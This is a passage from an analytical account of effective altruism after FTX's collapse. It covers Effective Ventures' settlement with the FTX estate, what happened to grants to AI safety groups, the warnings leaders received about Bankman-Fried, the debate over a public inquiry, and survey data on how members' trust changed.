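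Lempel said in *Statement On Charity Commission Inquiry Into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* in January 2023 that the charity was "not reliant on the FTX-related funds for its future operations". Yet Effective Ventures (EV) as a whole was in a financial crisis that winter. It had counted on millions more from FTX over the following years and did not know how much of its existing money it would have to return. Most of the contrast is probably because Lempel was speaking only for the British charity, which had received much less than the American one. EV UK had also set aside its remaining FTX money, the Charity Commission found, so its day-to-day budget no longer relied on it.

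EV UK and EV US settled with the FTX estate in December 2023. Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that the two charities had paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK paid $4,246,503 and EV US paid $22,540,000. The total was nearly a fifth of what the charities received from all donors in the year to June 2022, though only six months of that year fell in 2022.

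The estate let EV keep about $2.7 million that EV US had received in 2018 and 2019. Most of it dated from 2018, and gifts made more than four years before a bankruptcy are much harder to recover. The estate would also have had trouble proving that Alameda was already insolvent at the time. It had a strong case for recovering the 2022 money, and one reader of Habryka's post thought EV had probably concluded that it had no workable defence. By repaying that money in full, EV also avoided fighting fraud victims in court, which would have looked bad for an ethical movement.

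About $2.5 million of the American money was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, many of them for AI safety, had each received about $750,000. Nearly all the rest, around $18.5 million, was for CEA and Longview Philanthropy.

News of the settlement worried people who were about to make end-of-year donations. If they gave to Giving What We Can, for example, EV might use the money to settle with FTX's creditors. Robinson assured them that EV had already secured the whole sum, all of which had either come from FTX or been set aside for the settlement with the original donor's agreement. So at least one donor seems to have covered money that projects had already spent. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy, but EV didn't name anyone.

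The collapse took up money and time beyond the settlement. Legal fees for an internal investigation and related work exceeded $750,000. For months the boards met twice a week, and some staff worked without a day off from the collapse until the end of the year. The collapse also affected projects that had never taken FTX money.

### AI safety grantees

The public record on AI safety organisations is patchy. The FTX estate went to court over some grants, and a few recipients published what they did, but few of them separated what FTX had promised from what it had paid.

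| Organisation | Work | FTX money | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Research and public advocacy on AI risk | At least $6.5 million received | Estate sought a subpoena in October 2023; outcome unclear |
| Ought | AI tools that help people reason | $5 million awarded | Unclear how much FTX paid |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | The forums LessWrong and AI Alignment Forum, and office space | About $4 million received | Nearly all spent before the collapse; later settled |
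| Alignment Research Center | Research on making AI systems act in line with human interests | $1.25 million received | Returned in 2024, less costs |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants, many for AI safety | About $750,000 received | Repaid in EV's settlement |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Support for university research groups | Amount unclear | All returned after settlement proceedings |

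The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had the easiest decision about whether to return its FTX grant, because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law did not require its return. It acknowledged that the question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. In the month of the collapse, Open Philanthropy granted ARC $1.25 million over two years, the same amount as the FTX grant. This was probably a replacement, though neither side has said so publicly.

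By November 2022 Lightcone had spent almost all its FTX money as FTX had intended, and it was partway through renovating a building. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and owed more than it had until about the third quarter of that year. It offered the FTX estate roughly $700,000, a large part of its assets. The estate rejected this without a counter-offer and went to court. Open Philanthropy declined to fund a settlement, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing debts. Lightcone eventually settled. Tallinn helped fund the payment, according to a Lightcone statement quoted by the anonymous forum user CinnasVerses.

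The Center for AI Safety received its FTX money between May and September 2022. To find out what the payments were for, the estate's lawyers talked to the center by phone and email in August and October 2023. They then asked the court for a subpoena, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The lawyers said in their filing, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), that the center had refused to account for the money voluntarily. This is only the estate's account. The dispute evidently did not stop the center's work, as it had organised a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction from AI that spring. Berger's review lists the center among Open Philanthropy's grantees, so it had another large funder.

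The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) addressed its announcement partly to other recipients who might face similar proceedings. Stanford University, which had a far larger income than any of these organisations, also promised to return its FTX gifts, which totalled more than $5.5 million and were largely for pandemic research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*.

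These cases overstate how well grantees coped, because organisations that publish statements tend to have lawyers, reserves and other donors. More than half of the Future Fund's AI money up to June 2022 went out through regranters, often to individuals, hardly any of whom have publicly described what happened to them.

### Emergency support and closures

Soon after the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI safety, pandemics or longtermist community building. They could apply if FTX had not paid them, or if they had received money and wanted to set it aside for creditors. The short form asked for old application documents instead of new ones. Open Philanthropy said it would try to answer by each applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if the request was not urgent, though some answers might take longer. It also offered to work with other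 donors who might contribute more than $250,000.

Open Philanthropy judged applicants to the programme by its usual standard, which it was raising at the time. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them, but said it would consider the value of continuity.

One reader asked Open Philanthropy to promise to cover any clawbacks, which might cost little and would let grantees get on with their work. It declined. Another reader explained that such a promise could backfire, because administrators have little reason to sue a researcher with no savings unless a billionaire's foundation has agreed to pay.

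Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers. This is the only separate total it has published for the programme, and it is a minimum for the programme's spending because grants to organisations were listed individually among Open Philanthropy's other grants. The career grants are some evidence that people left projects FTX had funded, but how many left AI safety altogether is unknown.

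Smaller funders were short of money too. One way to make it go further was to pay independent researchers for three months at a time instead of a year. A grantmaker who opposed this expected many researchers to spend much of that time looking for jobs, and some to leave for universities or companies.

Some projects closed, though FTX was seldom the only reason. In March 2023, Lightcone closed its shared offices in Berkeley, which FTX money had helped fund. The offices were expensive, but Lightcone's staff had also begun to doubt whether the community that used them was doing good. FTX's influence is clearer in the case of Wytham Abbey, EV's manor house near Oxford. Open Philanthropy had agreed to fund the purchase when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. Berger wrote in 2024 that the grant would not have met the new standard, and that Open Philanthropy had asked EV to sell the house.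 He also regretted not objecting at the time, because critics had turned the building into a symbol of hypocrisy.

It is hard to reconstruct what the grantees would have achieved with the missing money. A researcher could in principle have compared grantees who happened to be paid in October 2022 with others who had similar projects but were still waiting in November, and followed both groups for a few years. No such study seems to exist. Comparing the whole field before and after the collapse would not isolate the effect of the lost money, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. AI safety then gained a great deal of public attention and many new recruits for reasons unrelated to its funding. The field kept going, but it may have lost some important work.

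### The Anthropic stake

FTX's largest payment to an organisation concerned with AI safety was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, about fifteen times what the Future Fund had given to AI safety by August 2022. *The New York Times*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024), dates the investment to 2021, but Anthropic announced the funding round, which Bankman-Fried led, in April 2022.

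The estate would have lost much of the shares' value by selling them as soon as it took over, because few buyers wanted a minority stake in a young AI company at the end of 2022. The market changed in late 2023, when Amazon said in September that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and Google agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion. The estate then asked the court for permission to sell at what it called "the most optimal and appropriate time", the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. In March 2024 it sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, which valued the whole stake at about $1.3 billion, and it sold the rest within months.

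The proceeds from the Anthropic shares went towards repaying creditors, so they did not help the charities whose grants FTX had failed to pay. The profit on the shares did affect the argument about whether grantees ought to return money. It was about thirty times EV's settlement, which came to roughly a third of one per cent of the $8 billion that customers had lost. FTX's administrators had first expected to repay customers only in part, but by May 2024 they expected most customers to receive about 118 per cent of their claims, according to Fortune (2024).

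The Alignment Research Center returned its grant, though it had said in 2022 that it might reconsider if customers were unexpectedly made whole. Whether they were depends on how their claims are valued. The estate used prices from 11 November 2022, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000 (Fortune, 2025). With a payout of 118 per cent, someone who had kept one bitcoin on FTX would get about $20,000, while a bitcoin in May 2024 cost more than $60,000. Many customers had also tired of waiting and sold their claims to hedge funds, some for about a tenth of face value, so part of any money that charities returned went to those investors.

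## Warnings and testimony: what leaders knew about Bankman-Fried and how they answered

EV settled with the FTX estate in December 2023, but many supporters cared more about whether the movement's leaders should have kept Bankman-Fried at a distance. Former colleagues had complained about his honesty more than four years before FTX failed. The evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from unnamed sources, people who had fallen out with him, or leaders who had reputations to protect and faced possible lawsuits.

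### The record in date order

Two news outlets did most of the reporting on the early warnings. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) came out a week after the bankruptcy and relied largely on one person who knew about CEA's board discussions. Semafor disclosed that Bankman-Fried was one of its investors. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* followed in March 2023, drawing on seven interviews and on documents from the period. Most of the leaders' answers come from MacAskill, who gave them in April 2024 in his forum post *Personal reflections on FTX* and in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*

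In the table, "admitted" means a leader or organisation involved has confirmed the event, "reported" means somebody has published it without that confirmation, and "disputed" means the accounts conflict. "CEA's US board" is the board that later became EV US's, as the umbrella charity was still called CEA at the time.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | Bankman-Fried gives to 80,000 Hours and CEA while trading at Jane Street | Admitted, without amounts |
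| About 2016 to 2019 | He sits on CEA's US board | Admitted for 2018 and 2019; the starting date is reported |
| October–November 2017 | He works as CEA's director of development | Reported |
| April 2018 | Four Alameda managers and about half the staff resign | Admitted; the reasons are disputed |
| 2018–2019 | Former colleagues complain about him to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky | MacAskill admits hearing complaints; what they said, and when, is disputed |
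| 2018 | CEA's trustees consider the allegations and take no action | Reported by Semafor |
| 2019 | CEA carries out an internal investigation relating to Alameda | Reported by TIME |
| Spring 2022 | MacAskill tells Elon Musk that he vouches for Bankman-Fried | Admitted; a lawsuit made the texts public |
| July 2022 | Someone warns a private leaders' channel that he is under criminal investigation | Reported by *The New Yorker*; MacAskill does not recall seeing it |

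The early gifts were larger than the leaders' accounts suggest. MacAskill told the podcast that he thought some had gone to 80,000 Hours and CEA. The journalist Michael Lewis reported that Bankman-Fried was one of CEA's largest donors while MacAskill was running it. An anonymous forum user who reviewed the public record in July 2024 wrote that Bankman-Fried had supplied at least a tenth of the money 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years. Neither organisation did anything wrong by accepting a young trader's donations, but the same user noted that 80,000 Hours had discussed FTX on its page of past mistakes without mentioning his donations.

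By the time Alameda's managers rebelled, Bankman-Fried had donated large sums to CEA and worked there, and he was still one of its trustees. A charity is responsible for dealing with complaints about a trustee's honesty, even if it can ignore gossip about a donor it doesn't know.

### The complaints of 2018

Alameda began as an effective altruist project. Its co-founder Tara Mac Aulay had been chief executive of CEA, and she and Bankman-Fried planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million, on terms that TIME's sources thought no ordinary investor would have offered.

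Within months the managers had lost confidence in Bankman-Fried. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at the firm, said nobody knew how much money it had, because it had no clear record of its trades and he kept pushing for more of them. She also said he treated the firm's own capital and its trading capital as one pool. A reader of MacAskill's post pointed out that a firm trading for its own profit has no particular reason to separate the two, although the complaint sounds like an early version of the FTX fraud. The managers' other complaints are harder to explain away. They said he had promised to share ownership of the firm and then registered himself as its sole owner, and three former employees said he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

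In early April 2018 four managers called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley, offered to buy him out, and said they would leave if he refused. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and not telling investors about poor results, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He left without answering and refused the next day. The four resigned, along with roughly half of the 30 employees.

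People who were there still disagree about the main issue in the quarrel. In one version, which the columnist Matt Levine took from Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, it was Bankman-Fried's refusal to tell investors that about $4 million had gone missing in transfers. A participant who looked up the agenda did not find this on it, and wrote that calling it the management team's central concern would be misleading. The participant also doubted that the affair was a benign management dispute. Another reader, who skimmed the book, thought Lewis had treated other problems as more important than the missing money.

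Four people who knew of the conversations said that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, before and after the meeting, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had gone back on the ownership agreement and was having relationships with subordinates. Two people told TIME that the leaders treated the warnings as "he said-she said". One senior figure wrote in an email to others that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at CEA, which may have made her easy to discount.

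CEA's trustees discussed the allegations in 2018 and did nothing, according to Semafor. The later report describes an internal investigation in 2019 that MacAskill helped carry out. The two accounts may describe the same event, with one date wrong. If MacAskill helped investigate, he was judging someone he had brought into the movement, which an outside board would probably not have allowed. CEA did not answer questions about the investigation, and the user who reviewed the record in 2024 found no leader who had publicly acknowledged it.

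None of the people who complained had warned of a specific crime or foreseen anything on the scale of the later fraud. A former Alameda employee argued in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* that those who quit before FTX existed could not have known firsthand how the two firms would later deal with each other. The serious charge is therefore narrower, that the people who left knew enough about Bankman-Fried's character to predict some kind of trouble and told leaders, who did too little about it.

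### MacAskill's account of what he heard

MacAskill agrees that he spoke to unhappy former Alameda staff. In *Personal reflections on FTX* he says he heard about the dispute only afterwards, which conflicts with reporting that warnings reached him in the weeks before the April meeting. He recalls people describing Bankman-Fried as reckless, bored by management, bad at handling conflict, and inclined to double down instead of accepting a lower return. Besides such complaints about competence, the reported warnings concerned lying and broken promises, and a reader asked MacAskill why his version left these out. He has said that he heard of one relationship Bankman-Fried had at early Alameda, but only in mid-2022, and that nobody described it to him as bad.

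He says he did not act on the complaints because events seemed to refute them. The people who left had predicted that Alameda would fail, and he believed them. But by 2021 Alameda and FTX appeared to be worth billions, and the investment firms Sequoia and BlackRock had backed FTX. The investor most involved in the 2018 dispute, whom MacAskill regarded as his most reliable source, had kept some money in Alameda. Some former staff and investors with old grievances traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund or took its grants. One former employee, quoted in the post, said of this period, "I had just conceded epistemic defeat on this issue."

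MacAskill showed a draft of this account to several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment in 2018, and they told him it was accurate. Their confirmation is good evidence that many of the early critics had changed their minds by 2022, but weaker evidence about what Mac Aulay told MacAskill in 2018, because he did not name the people he consulted.

Bouscal said that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay during a phone call in late 2018, while the two women were at Stockholm airport. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he had no memory of threatening anyone and had contacted the person concerned. He said she agreed that the conversation had been tense but did not think he had meant to intimidate her. He also remembered it as being about something other than Alameda.

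In his account of Bankman-Fried's departure from the US board, he asked the investor after the dispute whether the board should remove Bankman-Fried, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee later suggested that Bankman-Fried step down because he brought no distinctive skills, did not add to the board's diversity, and made things awkward now that CEA employed people who had quit his firm. The board began to reform itself in mid-2019, and Bankman-Fried agreed to go. On this account, he left more than a year after the walkout, and the charity treated the complaints as a staffing problem.

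MacAskill also describes a halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is impressive in one way is good in others. Before he joined the Future Fund as an adviser, he asked a successful cryptocurrency investor outside the movement about Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god." MacAskill now thinks he was too quick to trust people because they seemed to be on the same side, and that effective altruists should assume their colleagues are about as likely to commit a crime as anyone similar.

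The halo effect also influenced what MacAskill noticed about money. In May 2022 he praised Bankman-Fried's modest car, although he had visited the luxury complex in the Bahamas where FTX's staff lived. Nishad Singh had told him that they would have preferred something plainer but that it was the only place with enough security and room. MacAskill reasoned that a tenth share of a $30 million penthouse was about 0.01 per cent of Bankman-Fried's wealth, so it was compatible with giving away 99 per cent. The arithmetic is roughly right, but by the same reasoning, the money Bankman-Fried saved by driving a modest car was too small a share of his wealth to be evidence of frugality.

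### Doubts in 2021 and 2022

Some people inside the movement had more recent worries than those from 2018. One commented on MacAskill's post that in November 2021 they had put the risk of FTX's customers losing money at 10 per cent a year. They had in mind hackers and bad investments, not fraud, but had also heard that FTX was spending recklessly and buying its own tokens to support their price. They cut the estimate to 5 per cent in March 2022, after FTX had survived a market fall and passed an audit, and later lost some of their own savings in the bankruptcy. The forecast on Metaculus for a default on customer funds that year was 1.3 per cent.

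This person tried to pass the concerns on, but many people were too busy or not interested, and sharing sensitive information was risky. Someone who had heard the whole list showed no alarm and, when asked later, had forgotten most of it. The forecaster thought that several people had each known some of the facts but nobody had put them together.

Bankman-Fried wanted to call everything the FTX Foundation. MacAskill argued that a charity should not tie itself to a company, especially a cryptocurrency company, so the grant programme was called the Future Fund.

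MacAskill was less cautious when Musk was buying Twitter. He texted Musk, offering to introduce Bankman-Fried, whom he called his collaborator. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" In 2024 he explained that Bankman-Fried thought Twitter was a good investment that would leave him more to give away, and believed that a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that cryptocurrencies use, could help with moderating content. MacAskill had no strong view on either idea and only wanted the two to talk. He kept in touch with Musk because Musk had promised to give away at least half of his fortune, a gift that would have exceeded $100 billion.

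This reasonably explains why MacAskill made the introduction, but not why he vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill knew that half of Alameda's staff had once walked out. He could have said that he admired Bankman-Fried's plans for giving but could not speak to his business conduct. He has since written that he hates having helped improve Bankman-Fried's reputation.

The last known warning came in July 2022, four months before the collapse. According to *The New Yorker*, a member of a private Slack channel for the movement's leaders wrote that someone in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Personal reflections on FTX*, the writer said Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles and might get "much, much worse". The writer called this a serious public relations risk for the movement and assumed that the people handling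 publicity already knew.

Another participant told the magazine that hardly anyone responded beyond thanking the writer, and that the leaders could not all have missed the message. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing it. Nobody seems to have publicly denied that it exists or said who read it. The message was an unconfirmed tip that gave no details of the crime, but a charity waiting for a large grant from FTX could have used it as a reason to hold more cash.

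### The Mintz investigation

Soon after the collapse, EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, who had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that later tried Bankman-Fried, led the work. His team interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. In December, *EV updates* reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including trustees and project leaders, knew of the fraud.

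Halperin confirmed this in a public comment, adding that Ellison, Wang and Singh had all testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. They had a strong incentive to tell prosecutors about anyone else who knew, because their sentences depended on their cooperation. The finding on criminal knowledge is therefore about as solid as a private inquiry could make it.

But hardly anyone had accused EV's people of knowing about the fraud. Even the sources who said they had warned the leaders did not claim that. Mintz's finding could therefore be correct even if all the allegations about 2018 were true. EV did not publish what the lawyers learned about whether trustees had discounted the complaints, whether anybody checked Bankman-Fried before the charity accepted millions from him, or whether the charity should have promoted him as a model donor. The firm's client was EV, so the investigation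 presumably did not cover the conduct of people at Open Philanthropy, such as Karnofsky, except where it involved the charity.

In February 2021, after American prosecutors had charged Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency donor, over his exchange's weak controls on money laundering, CEA said it was drawing up a policy for vetting all its donors. According to Semafor, it had hired an outside firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. Bankman-Fried gave far more than that in 2022, but EV has not said whether it researched him or, if it did, what it found.

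Robinson gave two reasons for not publishing more. People had spoken to the investigators in confidence, and publication could waive legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep its lawyers' work secret from opponents in court. These reasons justify withholding transcripts, but the trustees could still have said briefly what they now thought they had got wrong.

### Why leaders said so little until 2024

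MacAskill condemned Bankman-Fried within days of the collapse, but for about 17 months afterward he said almost nothing in public about what he had known. He drafted a blog post almost immediately, but his own lawyers opposed it because they had seen people harm themselves by commenting on live cases. His advisers kept pushing back the date when it would be safe to publish. By March 2023 he was ready, but Mintz's investigation was under way, and the firm told him that his statements might influence other witnesses. As he remembers it, the firm said the draft was close to making it consider resigning.

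From November 2022, EV also had a formal policy requiring staff and trustees to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. It relaxed this slightly in late December. From February 2023, staff needed approval only to discuss EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX. By October 2024, the remaining limits covered the settlement, its legal consequences and EV's structure.

Robinson, who had taken over EV US in January 2023, later explained why MacAskill, the movement's best-known speaker, had needed permission to speak. A careless sentence could have helped the lawyers trying to recover FTX's money, and at first EV did not know how much of that money it held. Legal privilege works differently in Britain and America, so a document shared between the two charities might have lost its protection. Fiscal sponsorship had saved small projects a lot of paperwork, but it also put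 all the projects in the same legal entities. If something MacAskill said had provoked a lawsuit, Giving What We Can might have had to help pay for it.

Robinson acknowledged that the policy had made it much harder for the community to understand what had happened and had damaged trust in prominent people. EV had repeatedly underestimated how long the legal proceedings would last, and some staff stayed silent after the rules changed because they were afraid or confused. When he pressed the lawyers, he often found their advice broader than it needed to be. He was still unsure whether a strict policy had been a mistake overall.

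Legal caution explains most, but not all, of the delay. Mintz had finished its investigation by September 2023, and the settlement with the estate came in December. MacAskill then travelled, and one podcast host's schedule delayed him another month. The policy also did not bind people outside EV, such as Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy and did not answer TIME's questions.

Supporters disagreed about whether silence had served the movement. One reader of MacAskill's post, who had spent 20 years in a multinational company, thought the lawyers were right to advise it, because apologies would have persuaded the public that Bankman-Fried and effective altruism were the same thing, when the movement was among his victims. Another replied that companies that follow such advice usually also cut ties at once with everyone close to the scandal, whether or not they deserve it. Effective altruism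 had kept quiet without cutting ties with anyone, so outsiders saw neither an explanation nor any consequences. The second reader seems right that silence and cutting ties go together, though the lawyers had ruled out the alternative, an early and full account.

### The dispute over a public inquiry

Kagan's resignation from EV US's board in 2023 was the clearest sign that someone with inside knowledge objected to the leaders' conduct. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Kagan (2024) wrote that she had disagreed with the board and other leaders about their actions before and after the collapse. She said some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and tied the community to FTX, and had then been "uninterested in reforms or investigations". She supported repaying the estate and breaking up EV. She had planned to write more at the time, but it was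 very hard on her and she thought it would change nothing.

Kagan asked for an external investigation with public results, and for a clear statement of who, if anyone, leads effective altruism. She had sat on a board that dealt with the crisis, so her judgement carries more weight than an outsider's, but readers cannot check it because she named nobody and gave no examples.

Rob Bensinger, a long-standing member of the community, made the fullest argument for an inquiry in the comments on her post. He accepted that many leaders had pieced together what happened from private conversations, but argued that people tend to believe accounts in which their friends behaved well, and that nobody was cross-checking these accounts. Several people had thought Bankman-Fried untrustworthy while 80,000 Hours and MacAskill were presenting him as a hero, and Bensinger wanted to know how that discrepancy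 had lasted. He expected the answer to involve confusion more than malice, and thought it worth knowing either way.

The anonymous review of July 2024 also pointed out that no leader had explained the Slack warning or the reported CEA investigation. It objected to how the movement described its reforms. Robinson had told *The Washington Post* that EV had replaced leaders on its board and staff as part of institutional reform, yet Kagan had left the board because she thought reform was lacking. Habryka had asked repeatedly and knew of no leader EV had dismissed over FTX.

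Robinson answered in October 2024, when he was running CEA. He doubted that an inquiry would either rebuild trust or produce useful lessons. He argued that an investigator without legal powers would depend on volunteers, and the people who knew most had legal and personal reasons to refuse. They might talk if promised anonymity, but a vague, anonymised report would not convince sceptics. Investigators from inside the movement would lack credibility, and outsiders would struggle to understand it. An inquiry would also be expensive, and he thought the money and time would do more good elsewhere.

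Another objection was that effective altruism is not an organisation, so anyone proposing an inquiry should say who would investigate whom, and who would pay. A commenter who had worked at Alameda argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud however well people share them, so it hardly matters how well those about Bankman-Fried travelled. The commenter thought it would be better to ask the movement's rich donors to accept some of the controls that American law imposes on listed companies. Habryka replied that leaders were still relying on rumour as their main defence, and would go on doing so until a detailed case study showed them why it had failed.

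Robinson's argument is strong against an inquiry that tries to reconstruct every conversation since 2018. It is much weaker against a limited one. Several of the open questions concern the records of the charities he was running:

- when Bankman-Fried joined CEA's US board, and who proposed him
- what the trustees concluded about Alameda in 2018 or 2019
- what research EV did on him before accepting the 2022 grants

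Answering these questions would require access to old minutes and files, but no power to compel witnesses, and some of the answers would probably fit on a page. It would also cost far less than the Mintz investigation did. Robinson might have found that the files were missing or legally sensitive, but he did not say so.

The proposal had some support inside CEA. In November 2023, Julia Wise and two co-authors listed a comprehensive investigation among the projects they would like to see, but said they could not take it on. In April 2024, a forum user offered to begin one independently. As of early December 2026, no public inquiry of the kind Kagan wanted appears to have followed. The closest is the Charity Commission's report, which covered only the legal duties of EV UK's trustees.

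This shows fairly clearly that members could call for an investigation of their leaders but depended on the institutions to conduct one. Hundreds of people read and argued about the proposal without interference, but only the institutions had the necessary records and money, and they declined. Michels would have predicted this, although the leaders gave their reasons in public and some of those reasons were good.

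### How much of the inaction his money explains

One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich. Resource dependence theory predicts the same, since people who need a donor's money tend not to ask questions that might lose it. The timing of events only partly fits this explanation.

Bankman-Fried's personal standing explains what happened in 2018 better than money does. He had given generously on a trader's salary, but MacAskill expected Alameda to fail, which would have left him with little to give. One early employee who kept quiet said that Bankman-Fried's closeness to MacAskill discouraged people from speaking, especially if they hoped to work for the movement later. Another recalled Bankman-Fried boasting that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over any accuser. Freeman described this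 kind of power, in which friendships decide whose word counts and there is no formal procedure for complaints.

Karnofsky was reportedly among those who heard the complaints, and Open Philanthropy, funded by Moskovitz and Tuna, did not need FTX's money. Yet there is no public sign that he did any more about them than MacAskill did. He may have acted privately, and he had no formal duty to police another donor. Still, his apparent inaction suggests that dependence on FTX's money was not the only reason leaders did not act. Another was that nobody was responsible for handling such complaints. A forum user who took concerns about Bankman-Fried to CEA's community health team found it short of resources, and the team mostly dealt with problems between individuals.

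By 2022 money had become much more important. Beckstead was the person best placed to investigate Bankman-Fried, but he ran Bankman-Fried's foundation, a job that would not have existed without him. Some of the former critics who reassured MacAskill were receiving or handing out Future Fund grants. A reader of *Personal reflections on FTX* called their continued association with FTX meaningless as evidence, because it kept them close to the money.

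Some former Alameda staff kept a large part of their own savings on FTX. Wanting to please a donor doesn't explain that, so they must have believed the deposits were safe. But someone can trust an exchange with their savings and still doubt its founder's honesty, and those doubts should have worried a movement whose reputation was becoming tied to Bankman-Fried's.

The strongest defence of the leaders is that professional investors also missed the fraud, although they had better access and a great deal to lose. This is a good defence against the charge that charities should have discovered the theft, but a weaker one for ignoring warnings about Bankman-Fried's character, because investors and charities face different risks. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 25 per cent chance of being fraudulent and worthless, and a 75 per cent chance of tripling in value. The investment is worth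 2.25 times its price on average, so the investor may buy despite suspecting fraud, and can spread the risk over dozens of other companies. A charity gains only the grant, however well the donor's company does. If the donor turns out to be a fraud, the charity may have to return the grant, pay lawyers, and defend its name for years, as EV did.

MacAskill took the backing of Sequoia and BlackRock as a sign that the old complaints had been mistaken. He later concluded that nobody should rely on venture capitalists to detect fraud, because it is often not in their interest to look for it.

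Dependence on Bankman-Fried's money therefore probably explains little of what leaders failed to do in 2018, but much of their lack of curiosity in 2022. More curiosity probably would not have exposed the fraud, which only four people knew about. It would have been easier to find out that FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, which MacAskill now thinks would have been the most helpful thing to know. Beckstead could have asked about this before he agreed to run the foundation, and MacAskill before he agreed to advise it.

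## Surveys and membership counts: whether supporters stayed

Supporters who disliked how the leaders had handled Bankman-Fried could leave, but they could not vote the leaders out or make them hold an inquiry. Whether supporters left is one of the four tests of whether the movement outlasted its founders. Departures are hard to measure because effective altruism has no membership roll. The evidence comes from surveys, which people tend to stop answering once they leave, and from counts of activities such as pledging money or attending conferences, which rise and fall for many reasons besides trust.

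### What members said after the collapse

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the movement, runs the EA Survey, an online questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism (EA). The 2022 survey opened before FTX failed. In December, Rethink Priorities worked with CEA to add questions about the collapse, and offered them on a separate form to people who had already finished. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that about 3,600 people completed the main survey and 1,312 answered the new questions.

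Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10, both at the time of the survey and as they remembered it from the start of November. On average, the remembered rating was 0.54 points higher. Among the 951 who gave both ratings, 43 per cent had become less satisfied, 53 per cent had not changed and 4 per cent had become more satisfied. Most of those whose rating fell dropped by one point.

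Memory is unreliable for measuring a change this small. A year later, Rethink Priorities asked some of the same people how satisfied they had been just after the collapse. They remembered 6.9 on average but had answered 7.4 at the time, an error about as large as the drop in satisfaction. They may have been thinking of a low point in early 2023, after more bad news had come out.

Comparing ratings that people gave at different times is safer. The first three figures below come from *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023).

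| When people answered | Average satisfaction, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all respondents | 7.16 |
| 2022, only those who answered after the collapse | 6.95 |
| December 2023 to early January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

Rethink Priorities found that satisfaction fell during 2022 at every level of engagement. The overall fall could be exaggerated, because the most engaged people tend to answer the survey early and are also the most satisfied. The low figure for late 2023 comes from a follow-up with only 398 respondents, whom Rethink Priorities recruited by emailing earlier participants and posting on the movement's forum. The 2024 average did not differ significantly from 2020's.

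The share who thought they would probably still be involved in three years changed even less, from 84 per cent in 2022 to 86 per cent in 2024. Respondents were told to assume that the community would still exist in roughly its current form, so their answers did not capture doubts about whether it would.

### Trust in the ideas and trust in the leaders

*FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that the collapse left more respondents with concerns about the movement's institutions than about its philosophy. Fifty-eight per cent said it had given them concerns about organisations such as CEA that support the movement as a whole, 48 per cent about the leaders of those organisations, and 55 per cent about the community and its norms. Only 25 per cent said it had given them concerns about the principles of effective altruism, and 66 per cent disagreed that it had. Thirty-one per cent said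 they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting people who had worked at FTX or Alameda.

Highly engaged respondents, who were the most likely to know the leaders, worried less than others about the principles and more about the organisations and leaders. This would be unusual in a movement held together by devotion to particular people, where the inner circle is usually the last to lose faith in them.

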